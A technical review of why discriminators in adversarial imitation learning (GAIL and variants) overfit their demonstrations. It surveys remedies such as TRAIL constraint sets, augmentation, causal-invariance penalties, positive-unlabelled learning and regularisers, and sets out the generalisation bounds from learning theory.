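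Regularisation is a less convincing explanation. It is unclear whether GAIL's discriminator was regularised, and regularisation did not prevent memorisation in BigGAN. GAIL's held-out pass rate also fell on the lifting task despite heavy augmentation. Regularisation might still have been enough for the simpler robot data.

Wang and colleagues scored the held-out trajectories only once, after training, so a pass rate of 82% could be stable or could be one point on a falling curve. The quality of the policy also affects how soon memorisation becomes useful to the discriminator. With one demonstration, GAIL's best return was 29% of the expert's on Walker2d, 86% on Hopper, 98% on HalfCheetah and 107% on Ant. The discriminator's pass rate with four demonstrations was highest on Walker2d, where the policy was worst, and lowest on Ant, where it was best. This pattern would be expected if discriminators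 start to memorise once the policy becomes good, but a perfect discriminator's pass rate could also fall as the policy improves.

The results from images and simulated robots therefore do not contradict each other. We cannot tell whether GAIL's discriminator overfitted in the DiffAIL test without its scores for the training pairs.

A plot of an imitation discriminator's scores on training and held-out demonstrations over a whole run would show how overfitting develops, but no one appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026. *KlaskTron-IL* used expert validation data to find out which features its discriminator had learned, rather than to track its scores over time. One procedure in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* pauses the policy's updates while continuing to train the discriminator. Adding held-out demonstrations to this procedure would show how quickly a discriminator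 memorises its training demonstrations when the policy stays the same. Repeating it at several checkpoints would show whether memorisation speeds up as the policy improves.

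## Why discriminators overfit and what reduces it

A discriminator can lower its training loss with any feature that separates the demonstrations from the policy's samples, even one unrelated to skill. Three causes lead it to the wrong features, and a test on held-out demonstrations does not detect all three.

| Cause | Example | Does a held-out test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The training sample is small enough to memorise | The position of each block at the start of each demonstration | Yes, because new demonstrations have different positions |
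| The recording process leaves the same mark on every demonstration | The colour of the expert's gripper | No, because new demonstrations carry the same mark |
| Good policy samples have the label "policy" (false negatives) | A successful attempt that counts as non-expert | Only if the discriminator responds by memorising |

### Block positions and gripper colours

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms on 100 human demonstrations per task. The discriminator received camera images without actions. Each episode lasted 200 steps and scored one point for every step at which the task was complete.

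GAIL scored about 165 points on the basic lifting task, in which the arm picks up a red block, with an early-stopping rule that restarts an episode once the policy seems to be succeeding. When the researchers added a blue and a green block that play no part in the task, the score fell to about 30. They report that the discriminator had memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could tell perfectly whether a training image came from a demonstration or from the policy.

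Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, training episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the expert from the policy, and the policy did much better. In the other, Żołna and colleagues collected 25 extra demonstrations and scored them with the discriminator throughout training. The training demonstrations' scores approached 1, while the extra demonstrations' scores were below 0.5, like those of the policy's samples.

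The researchers also gave the expert's gripper a different colour from the policy's. This made GAIL's policy worse, even though the discriminator's training images had random changes in brightness and contrast. New demonstrations from the same set-up would show the same gripper, so a held-out test would not reveal this difference or the difference in action speed in *KlaskTron-IL*.

Testing the discriminator on the first few frames of an episode can reveal such marks. Neither the expert nor the policy has done much by then, so a sound discriminator should be unable to distinguish held-out expert frames from fresh policy frames. If it can, it is probably using a mark that the demonstrations share. Memorised block positions would not help, because both sets of frames would show new positions.

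Żołna and colleagues tested how much harm a discriminator can do when it perfectly distinguishes demonstration frames from policy frames. They replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame a reward of 0. The policy could still learn something because its replay buffer included the demonstrations. It earned about half as much as their own method on the basic task, but less than 5 points with the extra blocks.

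### Constraint sets and augmentation

Their method, TRAIL, penalises the discriminator for separating images that differ only in irrelevant ways. These images form two constraint sets, usually the first ten frames of the expert's episodes and of the policy's. The discriminator maximises

G(demonstrations, policy samples) − c · G(early expert frames, early policy frames)

where G is GAIL's objective. The switch c is 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. A discriminator that recognises demonstrations by their block positions can do so in the early frames too, and the second term then makes it unlearn those positions.

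TRAIL reached expert-level performance on four tasks that had no deliberate distractions, including one where GAIL with early stopping failed completely. Its discriminator's scores for the 25 held-out demonstrations stayed close to those for the training demonstrations throughout the run, which is direct evidence here that the discriminator generalised better.

Choosing the frames requires some knowledge of the task. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well, but performance gradually declined with more, presumably because later frames contain behaviour that the discriminator should learn. Frames from a random policy, run in both the expert's and the learner's set-up, worked about as well. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no suitable constraint set.

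TRAIL also depends on augmentation, which shows the discriminator a slightly different version of an image each time, so it cannot rely on exact pixel values. The researchers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, added noise, and sometimes hid one of the cameras. The table shows the best average score within 12 hours of training.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
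|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, neither remedy helped much on its own. One likely reason is that augmentation changes colours and textures but mostly preserves the arrangement of the blocks, while the constraint sets target the arrangement but do not stop the network from memorising other details. Żołna and colleagues compared only the policies' scores with and without augmentation, so the effect of augmentation on held-out demonstrations is unknown.

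*Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses augmentations that match the known visual difference between the expert's and the learner's environments. For example, if the lighting differs, the augmentations should vary the lighting randomly. This can remove a visual feature that the expert demonstrations share, but only if the designer anticipated it.

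### Features that hold in every setting

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to avoid having to name the irrelevant features. They distinguish causal features, which indicate expert behaviour in every setting, from spurious ones, which do so only in some. If the discriminator learns a spurious feature, the policy is trained to reproduce it. They compare this to a camera operator rewarded by a classifier of cows and camels. If the classifier relies on the background, the operator may film scenery with no animal in it.

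Their remedy adds a penalty for each setting *e*:

λ · (dL_e/dw)², evaluated at w = 1

L_e is the discriminator's loss in that setting after multiplying all its logits by *w*. The derivative is zero if the logits already have the best scale for the setting. Suppose a lighting feature contributes a logit of +2 or −2. In one setting it identifies the source correctly 88% of the time, which is the accuracy a logit of 2 implies, so the derivative is 0. In another it is right only half the time, so the logits are much too large and the derivative is 0.76. The discriminator can reduce the total penalty by relying on features that are equally informative in both settings.

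This requires training data from different settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest pooling demonstrations from several sources, or using a replay buffer with samples from many past policies. Neither would help if every demonstration showed a light gripper and every policy sample a dark one, because colour would then separate demonstrations from policy samples equally well in every setting.

They measured only the policy's return. When they trained GAIL with SAC, the penalty raised the return on all four simulated robots. On Ant, for example, it rose from 2,163 to 4,291, while a gradient penalty reached 3,292. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the gradient penalty did better on HalfCheetah, at 4,118 against 2,788. They report a consistent benefit on a simple navigation task, but their results there are mixed. With two discriminator updates per round, GAIL had a return of −22,320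 without the penalty and a lower return, −27,169, with the best of four penalty strengths.

### Smoother and noisier discriminators

Other regularisers restrict the network without specifying which features are irrelevant. The gradient penalty adds λ(‖∇h(x̂)‖ − k)² to the loss, where *h* is the logit, x̂ is a random point between an expert sample and a policy sample, and the target slope *k* is usually 0 or 1. Spectral normalisation limits the slope everywhere by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value. With suitable activation functions, the logits of two inputs then differ by no more than the distance between the inputs.

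Limiting how fast the discriminator's logit can change with its input makes it harder to memorise isolated points. Suppose the logit can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If a training pair has a logit of 2 and a held-out pair is 0.3 away, the held-out logit must be at least 1.7, so the score can fall only from 0.88 to 0.85. But a different gripper colour changes many pixels at once, so the distance is large and the limit allows a large difference in score. Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalisation slightly improved GAIL but did not prevent its failure with the extra blocks. They argue that general regularisers may even worsen the problem, because a spurious feature is often easier to learn than a relevant one.

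The variational bottleneck restricts how much information about a sample reaches the classifier. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) place an encoder before the classifier. For each sample, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the classifier receives a random draw from that distribution. A penalty keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between these distributions and a standard normal distribution within a set limit. The penalty's weight rises when the average divergence exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit.

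For example, suppose the encoder maps expert samples to N(0.5, 1) and policy samples to N(−0.5, 1). The divergence is 0.125, and the best classifier is right 69% of the time. Moving the means to 2 and −2 raises the accuracy to 98%, but it also raises the divergence sixteenfold, to 2. A tight limit on the divergence therefore forces the two groups to overlap, and the encoder has to use what the limit allows to encode the differences that best separate them. Those differences may be irrelevant to the task, because perfect separation requires one bit of information whether that bit describes the quality of a movement or the lighting.

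Peng and colleagues report large improvements in imitating acrobatic movements and in learning from raw video. They mainly aimed to stop the discriminator from becoming so accurate that the policy gets no useful guidance. A discriminator can become that accurate without overfitting, so a better policy does not prove that the bottleneck improved generalisation.

A simpler way to restrict the network is to fix most of its weights. Żołna and colleagues trained a tiny discriminator on top of a randomly initialised image network, which they kept frozen. With early stopping, this method beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, unlike ordinary GAIL, but TRAIL was still clearly better.

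### Comparisons of regularisers

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) concludes that limiting the discriminator's slope is essential for reaching expert performance efficiently when training from a replay buffer. Orsini and colleagues disagree. They obtained excellent results without any explicit regulariser on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, though regularisation made a difference on harder tasks, such as controlling a simulated humanoid or a five-fingered hand.

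Spectral normalisation gave the best policy returns overall in the comparison. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay (which pulls the network's weights towards zero) were only slightly behind. Dropout and weight decay worked best at unusually strong settings. Dropout switched off half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the weight-decay coefficient was 10, far above the usual values.

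The ranking depends partly on the learning rate. Without a regulariser, the discriminator did best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning itself regularises the discriminator. A comparison at a single learning rate could therefore exaggerate the benefit of an explicit regulariser.

Chirra and colleagues obtained a very different ranking on three simplified Atari games. They tested GAIL's reward and a new reward formula, bounded between 0 and 1, that they found with the help of a language model. The table gives average returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

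| Reward | No regulariser | Weight decay | Entropy bonus | Spectral normalisation | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| New formula | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The entropy bonus encourages discriminator scores near 0.5. For GAIL, every regulariser lowered the average return, and spectral normalisation lowered it by far the most. Chirra and colleagues took their settings from Orsini and colleagues, who had tuned them on simulated robots, so they may not suit these games. The result also depends on the reward formula, because spectral normalisation did no harm with the new one.

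Neither study scored held-out demonstrations, so a regulariser could rank higher because it makes policy training more stable, rather than because it helps the discriminator generalise. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) notes that researchers commonly justify reward regularisation as protection against overfitting, but understand less about its effect on how fast a policy learns from finite demonstrations.

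### Human demonstrations

Orsini and colleagues compared human and machine-generated demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door and hammering a nail. With human demonstrations, regularisation helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better. The researchers infer that a discriminator can overfit more easily to the quirks of human behaviour.

With human data, hiding the actions from the discriminator also worked better, whereas including them usually helped with machine-generated data. The human demonstrators could end an episode when they considered the task complete, but the policy always had to act for 200 steps. The policy may therefore have had to make similar movements at a different speed, in which case the actions would indicate who produced them rather than how skilled they were. Held-out demonstrations from the same people would differ from the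 policy's behaviour in the same way.

These results come from only two tasks, and some of the hammering demonstrations may have been failures. They are still a reason to be cautious about the DiffAIL test and other experiments in which a trained policy supplies all the demonstrations.

### False negatives

The third cause is that good policy samples are labelled non-expert. Suppose the expert always succeeds, the policy succeeds with probability *p*, and the discriminator sees only whether an attempt succeeded. Its optimal score for a success is 1/(1 + p). Its lowest possible average loss is 0 when the policy always fails, 0.48 when it succeeds half the time, 0.66 at 90% and 0.69 when it always succeeds. An irrelevant feature that showed whether each sample came from the expert or the policy would reduce the loss to 0 in each case, so it helps the discriminator more as the policy improves.

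False negatives would weaken the reward for success but cause no generalisation gap if data were unlimited and the expert and agent data had no irrelevant differences. With few demonstrations, false negatives make the discriminator more likely to memorise those demonstrations, which a held-out test can detect. They can also make it rely on an irrelevant feature that all the demonstrations share, which the test would miss.

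*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* tests how much harm it does to label the policy's successful attempts as negative examples. The policy follows written instructions in BabyAI, a grid world of coloured objects. In a diagnostic version of GAIL, the researchers used the true reward to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. The policy never received that reward.

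They also tried a remedy that does not need the true reward. Before showing a policy's attempt to the discriminator, they replaced its instruction with a different one chosen at random. For example, an attempt that reached the yellow key might be paired with the instruction to go to a green ball. The attempt fails the new instruction, so the "non-expert" label is almost always correct. A second discriminator learned to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones, and the policy received the average of the two discriminators' rewards.

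| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | Successes removed | Instructions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | about 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

With 64 times as many demonstrations, GAIL's success rates were 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9%. False negatives therefore lowered success most when demonstrations were scarce, which fits the idea that they encourage memorisation. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured only the policy's success. Removing successes also gives the discriminator information about which attempts failed, which may explain some of the improvement.

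One variant uses expert recordings for both classes. Demonstrations paired with their own instructions are positive, and the same demonstrations paired with wrong instructions are negative. A mark left by the recording process can't separate the classes, since both contain it. The discriminator's accuracy on held-out demonstrations would also not depend on the policy, so a researcher could use ordinary validation data to decide when to stop training. The researchers suggest this variant but did not try it.

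The variant's discriminator isn't trained on the policy's behaviour, so the policy can exploit the discriminator's errors. On the third task, the success rate was only 53.1% even with all 250,000 demonstrations. Adding the discriminator for finished demonstrations raised it to 99.6%.

Replacing instructions works only if the policy has several possible goals. The early-stopping rule of Żołna and colleagues also works with a single goal. It restarts an episode when the discriminator's score has exceeded the episode's median for ten steps in a row, so the policy's data contain few successes. This brought GAIL to human-level performance on three tasks. A fixed limit of 50 steps worked on only some tasks. Early stopping alone was not enough with the extra blocks, because the discriminator could still tell expert data from policy data before the policy succeeded.

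### Positive-unlabelled learning

Xu and Denil leave the policy's successes in the training data but treat all of its samples as an unlabelled mixture with an expert-like share η. Their estimate of the loss on failures comes from splitting the policy's average loss in two:

R⁰_policy = η · R⁰_successes + (1 − η) · R⁰_failures

R⁰ is the average loss when samples have the label 0. If the successes look like the demonstrations, R⁰_expert can replace R⁰_successes. Adding η times R¹_expert, the demonstrations' loss when they have the label 1, gives the full objective:

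η · R¹_expert + (1 − η) · R⁰_failures = η · R¹_expert + R⁰_policy − η · R⁰_expert

With a flexible network, this formula can reward memorisation. Suppose η is 0.5 and the discriminator scores every training demonstration at 0.9999 and every policy sample near 0. R⁰_expert is then about 9.2, and the estimated loss on failures is about −4.6, although the true loss cannot be negative. The discriminator could lower the estimate without limit by scoring the demonstrations ever closer to 1.

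Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 100 labelled positive examples and 59,900 unlabelled ones. Its loss on the training data became negative, while its loss on test data ended up higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on only 150 labelled digits. They solved this by not letting the estimated loss on negatives fall below zero. Xu and Denil use the same correction with a small tolerance β:

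η · R¹_expert + max(−β, R⁰_policy − η · R⁰_expert)

Xu and Denil appear to swap the expert and policy data in the second term when they write this objective with logarithms. Orsini and colleagues give a version that matches the formula above.

When the second term falls below the limit, Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction rather than just ignoring the term. In imitation learning, this step would lower the scores of the demonstrations and raise those of the policy's samples, partly undoing the memorisation.

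On the robot-lifting task, Xu and Denil's policy learned much faster than GAIL's and came close to the expert's performance. It also beat GAIL by a wide margin at stacking cubes, though it fell short of the best possible performance. On lifting, their discriminator continued to accept all the held-out demonstrations as expert, while the share accepted by GAIL's discriminator fell.

The method is sensitive to η. Xu and Denil trained with several values of it, then scored held-out demonstrations and held-out failures at the end of each run. At 0.5, the discriminator classified both correctly and the policy performed best. They warn that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, 0.7 worked well on most tasks.

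Orsini and colleagues found the positive-unlabelled loss less effective than spectral normalisation on most tasks, but more effective on the two with human demonstrations. The lower limit on the second term helped on the walking and running tasks, but the loss worked much better without it on the hand tasks. They measured only returns, so their results do not show whether removing the limit increased memorisation.

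*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses the roles for demonstrations of mixed quality, treating them as the unlabelled mixture and the policy's samples as the labelled class. The original version assumes that every demonstration is a success, which may not be true of human data.

Xu and Denil also tested a version of the lifting task in which the irrelevant objects had different shapes in the demonstrations and in the policy's environment, so the discriminator could identify the source of any image from those objects alone. The policy trained with positive-unlabelled learning still did better than the one trained with GAIL.

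The objective explains part of this advantage. GAIL's loss is lowest when the discriminator uses the objects to separate the sources perfectly. With β = 0, the positive-unlabelled loss is zero for that discriminator, but also for one that scores all successes near 1 and all failures near 0, provided η is correct. The loss therefore allows, but does not favour, using the irrelevant objects. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which policy samples count as successes depends on what the network learns most easily.

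## What the theory of generalisation guarantees

Learning theorists have proved bounds on how far a policy can differ from the expert when the discriminator sees only a sample of the expert's behaviour. These bounds depend on how many different functions the discriminator can compute, which regularisers restrict. The theory explains why the discriminator should be neither too flexible nor too simple, but the bounds are usually too loose to be informative when there are only a few demonstrations.

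### Why samples mislead the Jensen–Shannon divergence

With an ideal discriminator and unlimited data, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that estimates of this divergence from samples can be as wrong as possible. For example, the divergence between a normal distribution and a finite sample from it is log 2, the maximum, whatever the size of the sample. An unrestricted discriminator reaches this maximum by scoring the sampled points at 1 and everything else at 0.

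The estimate can be wrong in either direction. If the policy behaves exactly like the expert, the true divergence is 0, but the estimate is log 2 because a sample of the policy's pairs and a sample of the expert's will have no pair in common. A policy that falls over at once gets the same estimate. If a policy visited only the recorded pairs, the estimate would be near 0, but the true divergence would be log 2.

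The Wasserstein distance allows only discriminators whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, but it has the same problem with high-dimensional data. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) restates Arora and colleagues' result as a sample size. For both measures, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε raised to a power that increases with the dimension. If that power were equal to the dimension, halving the error for Walker2d, whose data have 23 dimensions, would take 2²³ (about 8 million) times as much data.

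Theorists therefore use the neural network distance, which considers only the discriminators in a given class *C*, such as all networks of a certain size:

dist(p, q) = max over D in C of { E_p[D] − E_q[D] }

This distance is the largest difference in mean score that any discriminator in the class can find between two distributions. It simplifies GAIL's objective, which contains logarithms. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, obtained nearly the same results for objectives like GAIL's.

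Arora and colleagues showed that the sample distance is within ε of the true distance if the number of samples is at least about p/ε², up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, where *p* is the number of parameters in the discriminator. Halving the error therefore takes only about four times as much data. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) proves that no other estimator's error shrinks faster as the sample grows.

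Even so, p/ε² can be large. A discriminator with 23 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 12,601 parameters. For an error of 0.1, the rule gives an estimate of more than a million samples, whereas four full trajectories contain 4,000 pairs.

### What a small distance can hide

The neural network distance is easier to estimate because it ignores differences that no discriminator in the class can detect. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator with *p* parameters can barely distinguish a distribution from a fixed list of roughly p/ε² points drawn from it. A policy could therefore lack much of the expert's variety and still be a small distance from the expert. More training examples would not help, because the size of the network limits what the discriminator can detect.

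Zhang and colleagues showed that a neural network distance of exactly zero implies identical distributions if weighted sums of the discriminators in the class can approximate any bounded continuous function. Even a class of single-neuron networks can meet this condition. In practice the distance is never exactly zero, and a small value guarantees less as the dimension rises. For one such class, Zhang and colleagues bounded a stricter measure of difference by the neural network distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3), where *d* is the dimension. With 23 dimensions the power is 1/13, so a neural network distance of 0.01 only guarantees that the stricter measure is at most about 0.70, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

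### Fitting random labels

The number of parameters is a crude measure of how easily a class of discriminators can overfit. Rademacher complexity measures this directly. Take *m* samples, toss a fair coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the discriminator in the class whose scores agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement over many sets of coin tosses:

R = E_σ [ max over D in C of (1/m) Σ σ_i D(z_i) ]

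Here z_i is a sample and σ_i is its random label. Since the labels contain no information, any agreement is memorisation.

Suppose all scores lie between −1 and 1. A class flexible enough to match every possible labelling has a complexity of 1, the maximum. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because a fixed function agrees with random labels no better than chance. The class of all constant functions can fit random labels only to the extent that one label is more common than the other, so its complexity for 4,000 samples is about 0.013.

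### A bound on the distance between policy and expert

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, used Rademacher complexity to bound how far GAIL's policy can be from the expert. Their Lemma 2 assumes *m* independent expert pairs and *m* independent policy pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

dist(d_E, d_π) ≤ A + 2R_E + 2R_π + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m) + ε

The left-hand side is the true distance between the two occupancy measures.

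| Term | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Smallest distance from the demonstrations that any available policy can reach, measured on samples | A more flexible policy |
| 2R_E + 2R_π | The class's ability to fit random labels on the expert's and the policy's pairs | A simpler discriminator class or more data |
| 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m) | Allowance for an unlucky sample, where Δ is the largest absolute score | More data |
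| ε | How far training falls short of the best available policy | Better optimisation |

The complexity and sampling terms together form the estimation error. If the class can fit any random labelling and Δ is 1, the complexity terms alone add up to 4. The distance cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative in that case.

The distance matters only if it limits how much worse the policy performs, and this is what Theorem 2 establishes. Let V be a policy's expected discounted return under the true reward *r*. Then

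V_E − V_π ≤ ‖r‖_C / (1 − γ) · (A + 2R_E + 2R_π + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m) + ε)

The new factor, ‖r‖_C, is called the compatible coefficient. It measures how hard it is to build the true reward from discriminators in the class. If the reward is written as a constant plus a weighted sum of discriminators, r = c₀ + c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + …, the coefficient is the smallest possible value of |c₁| + |c₂| + …, leaving out c₀, over all ways of writing r in this form. For example, if r = 5 + 3D₁ − 2D₂, the coefficient is at most 3 + 2 = 5.

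The proof starts from the fact that a policy's return is its average reward divided by 1 − γ. The constant c₀ cancels in the difference between two returns. The average of each D_i differs between expert and policy by at most the neural network distance, so the average of *r* differs by at most that distance times the total weight. This step needs the class to contain −D whenever it contains D, which Zhang and colleagues assume explicitly.

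*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by the same authors, makes a stronger assumption than Theorem 2. It assumes that the discriminator class can express the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the expert's occupancy, for every available policy. That logarithm is infinite wherever only the policy or only the expert goes. Theorem 2 requires only that the class can express the true reward.

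In both versions, the bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task, whereas the bound for behavioural cloning grows with the square of that length. Xu and colleagues tested the two methods with three expert trajectories. At γ = 0.999, GAIL reached 81% to 98% of the expert's discounted return on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, compared with 13% to 32% for behavioural cloning. At γ = 0.9, behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on all three tasks. The results fit the theory's prediction about task length, but they don't test its claims about the discriminator.

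### The discriminator can be too simple

A simpler discriminator class lowers the estimation error but may raise the compatible coefficient. Constant functions are the extreme case. A constant has the same mean under every distribution, so the neural network distance is always zero on both training and unseen data. The class generalises perfectly, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one or express any reward that varies.

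Shrinking the scores does not improve the guarantee either. Halving every function in the class halves the distance, the complexity and Δ, but it doubles the weights needed to build the true reward, so the bound on the return stays the same. Removing functions that help with memorisation but not with expressing the reward does improve it. In the lifting task of Żołna and colleagues, for instance, a discriminator needs to detect whether the red block is in the air but does not need the starting positions of the other blocks.

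Xu and colleagues looked for this trade-off by varying the gradient penalty coefficient. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with three demonstrations of 1,000 steps and three random seeds. Coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave better policies than 0 or 10.

This agrees with the theory, but Xu and colleagues measured only returns, so the moderate penalties may have helped by stabilising training rather than by improving generalisation. The poor result at a coefficient of 10 also does not show that the class had become too simple, because their penalty favours a slope of 1, and a very strong one pushes the discriminator away from constant functions as well as steep ones. They report that a coefficient of 10 works well in a variant of GAIL based on the Wasserstein distance.

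A prediction about network depth also failed. Xu and colleagues' complexity bound for networks with *L* layers is proportional to L^(3/2) · b^(L−1), where *b* limits how much each layer can stretch its input. If *b* is 2, going from four layers to three cuts the bound by about two thirds, but they did not find that removing layers made much difference to GAIL's performance.

### How many independent samples are in four demonstrations?

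Lemma 2 assumes independent pairs, but neighbouring steps of a trajectory are strongly correlated. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05 (a bound that holds with 95% probability), the sampling term for four demonstrations of 1,000 steps is 12√(log 40 / 4,000), or about 0.36, if all 4,000 pairs are independent. If only the four trajectories count as independent, the term is about 11.5, and the bound is useless because the distance cannot exceed 2. Bringing the term below 2 requires at least 133 independent samples.

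The constants in such bounds are somewhat arbitrary. The proof of Lemma 2 gives a slightly smaller sampling term than the lemma itself. Zhang and colleagues' term, 2Δ√(2 log(1/δ)/m), is smaller still, partly because their bound includes sampling error only in the real data, not the generated data.

| Independent samples | Lemma 2 as stated | Lemma 2 as proved | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
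| 4,000 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 2.4 |

With four independent samples, all three exceed 2 even before adding the complexity terms.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, take a middle course between these extremes. They assume that the dependence between two steps of a trajectory fades exponentially as the steps move apart. In their proof, they split each trajectory into blocks and analyse the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. Blocks within each group are nearly independent because at least one block from the other group lies between them. With *n* trajectories of *T* steps, the effective number of samples is nT/ζ, where ζ is roughly the number of steps before the dependence becomes negligible.

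If the dependence falls by a factor of *e* every ten steps and the other constants in Chen and colleagues' formula are 1, the formula gives a ζ of about 99 for trajectories of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05. Four demonstrations are then equivalent to about 40 independent samples. Doubling the length of each would raise this to about 75.

Longer recordings help much less if some of the dependence between time steps never fades. In a lifting task, the objects' initial positions affect the whole episode, so a longer recording adds no new initial positions. The analysis also assumes that the expert's behaviour has the same distribution at every time step, which is not true of a task with a beginning and an end. Running fits these assumptions better, although a very regular stride stays predictable for many time steps.

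Even when the assumptions hold, the complexity of the discriminator can make the bound uninformative. For networks with *D* layers of width *d*, Chen and colleagues' main term is

√(d² D · log(D√(d · nT/ζ))) / √(nT/ζ)

For networks with three layers of width 100, the generalisation bound is about 62 with 40 effective samples and would still be about 7.5 with 4,000 independent samples, not counting an unspecified constant. The largest possible distance for these networks is below 3.

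Chen and colleagues' experiments used 500 demonstrations per task and mainly tested whether training converges. They compared an ordinary discriminator network with one whose first two layers stayed at their random starting values. The ordinary network, which can compute more functions, gave slightly better policies but less stable training. According to the theory, extra flexibility should also do less harm with so many demonstrations.

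### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on how quickly the error falls as the number of demonstrations grows. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) analyses a method that also learns a model of the environment. The number of demonstrations it needs for an error ε is proportional to

variance × log(size of the reward class) / ε²

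The variance here measures the randomness in the expert's results, and the reward class corresponds to the discriminator class. In the most favourable case, the number of demonstrations required falls to log(size of the reward class)/ε. Imitating a very consistent expert therefore takes fewer demonstrations, which would favour benchmarks whose demonstrations all come from one trained policy over benchmarks that use human data.

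*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) achieves the faster rate even with a random expert. Its algorithm adds a penalty on the squared reward and another that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. With *N* expert trajectories and *K* practice episodes, the error is at most of order 1/N + 1/K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many at the usual 1/√N rate.

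A simplified case shows why a squared penalty helps. Suppose the reward for some behaviour is a single number *r*, and *a* is the true difference in how often the expert and the policy show that behaviour. The discriminator maximises a·r − (α/2)r², where α is the strength of the penalty, so the best reward is a/α. If the demonstrations give an estimate of *a* that is off by *e*, the chosen reward is off by e/α, but the true objective is only e²/(2α) below its maximum. An estimation error of about 1/√N therefore lowers the objective by only about 1/N.

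The faster rate applies to the objective with both penalties, not to the ordinary difference in return between expert and policy. The squared penalty limits the size of the reward rather than its smoothness, so the result does not explain why a gradient penalty helps. The algorithm differs from GAIL in other ways, such as adding explicit exploration bonuses.

The sample size in the bound is the number of whole trajectories, so the steps within a trajectory need not be independent. The bound also depends on task length and on the complexity of the reward and value functions, so a practitioner cannot tell from the rate alone whether four demonstrations are enough.

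### What the bounds mean for a held-out test

The theory bounds the largest gap that any discriminator in the class can have between its results on training demonstrations and on new ones, so the bound also applies to the trained discriminator. If that bound were small, a held-out test would be unnecessary. With few demonstrations it is usually too large to be useful, so the trained discriminator's gap has to be measured on held-out demonstrations.

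The measurement can be much more precise than the bound because it concerns one fixed function. Suppose a discriminator's scores lie between −1 and 1 and are averaged over each of 36 held-out trajectories. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample mean, the overall average is within 0.45 of its true value with 95% probability. This requires the trajectories to be independent of each other, but not the steps within them. The mean score on the training demonstrations is known exactly, so the generalisation gap is also known to within 0.45. The sampling term in Lemma 2 was 11.5 when only the four training trajectories counted as independent.

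A large measured gap shows that the discriminator class contains at least one function that overfits these demonstrations, but a small gap does not show that the class is simple, because training may not have found the functions that overfit. For example, the very low learning rates that worked well for Orsini and colleagues don't change the class, but they may keep the discriminator from reaching those functions.

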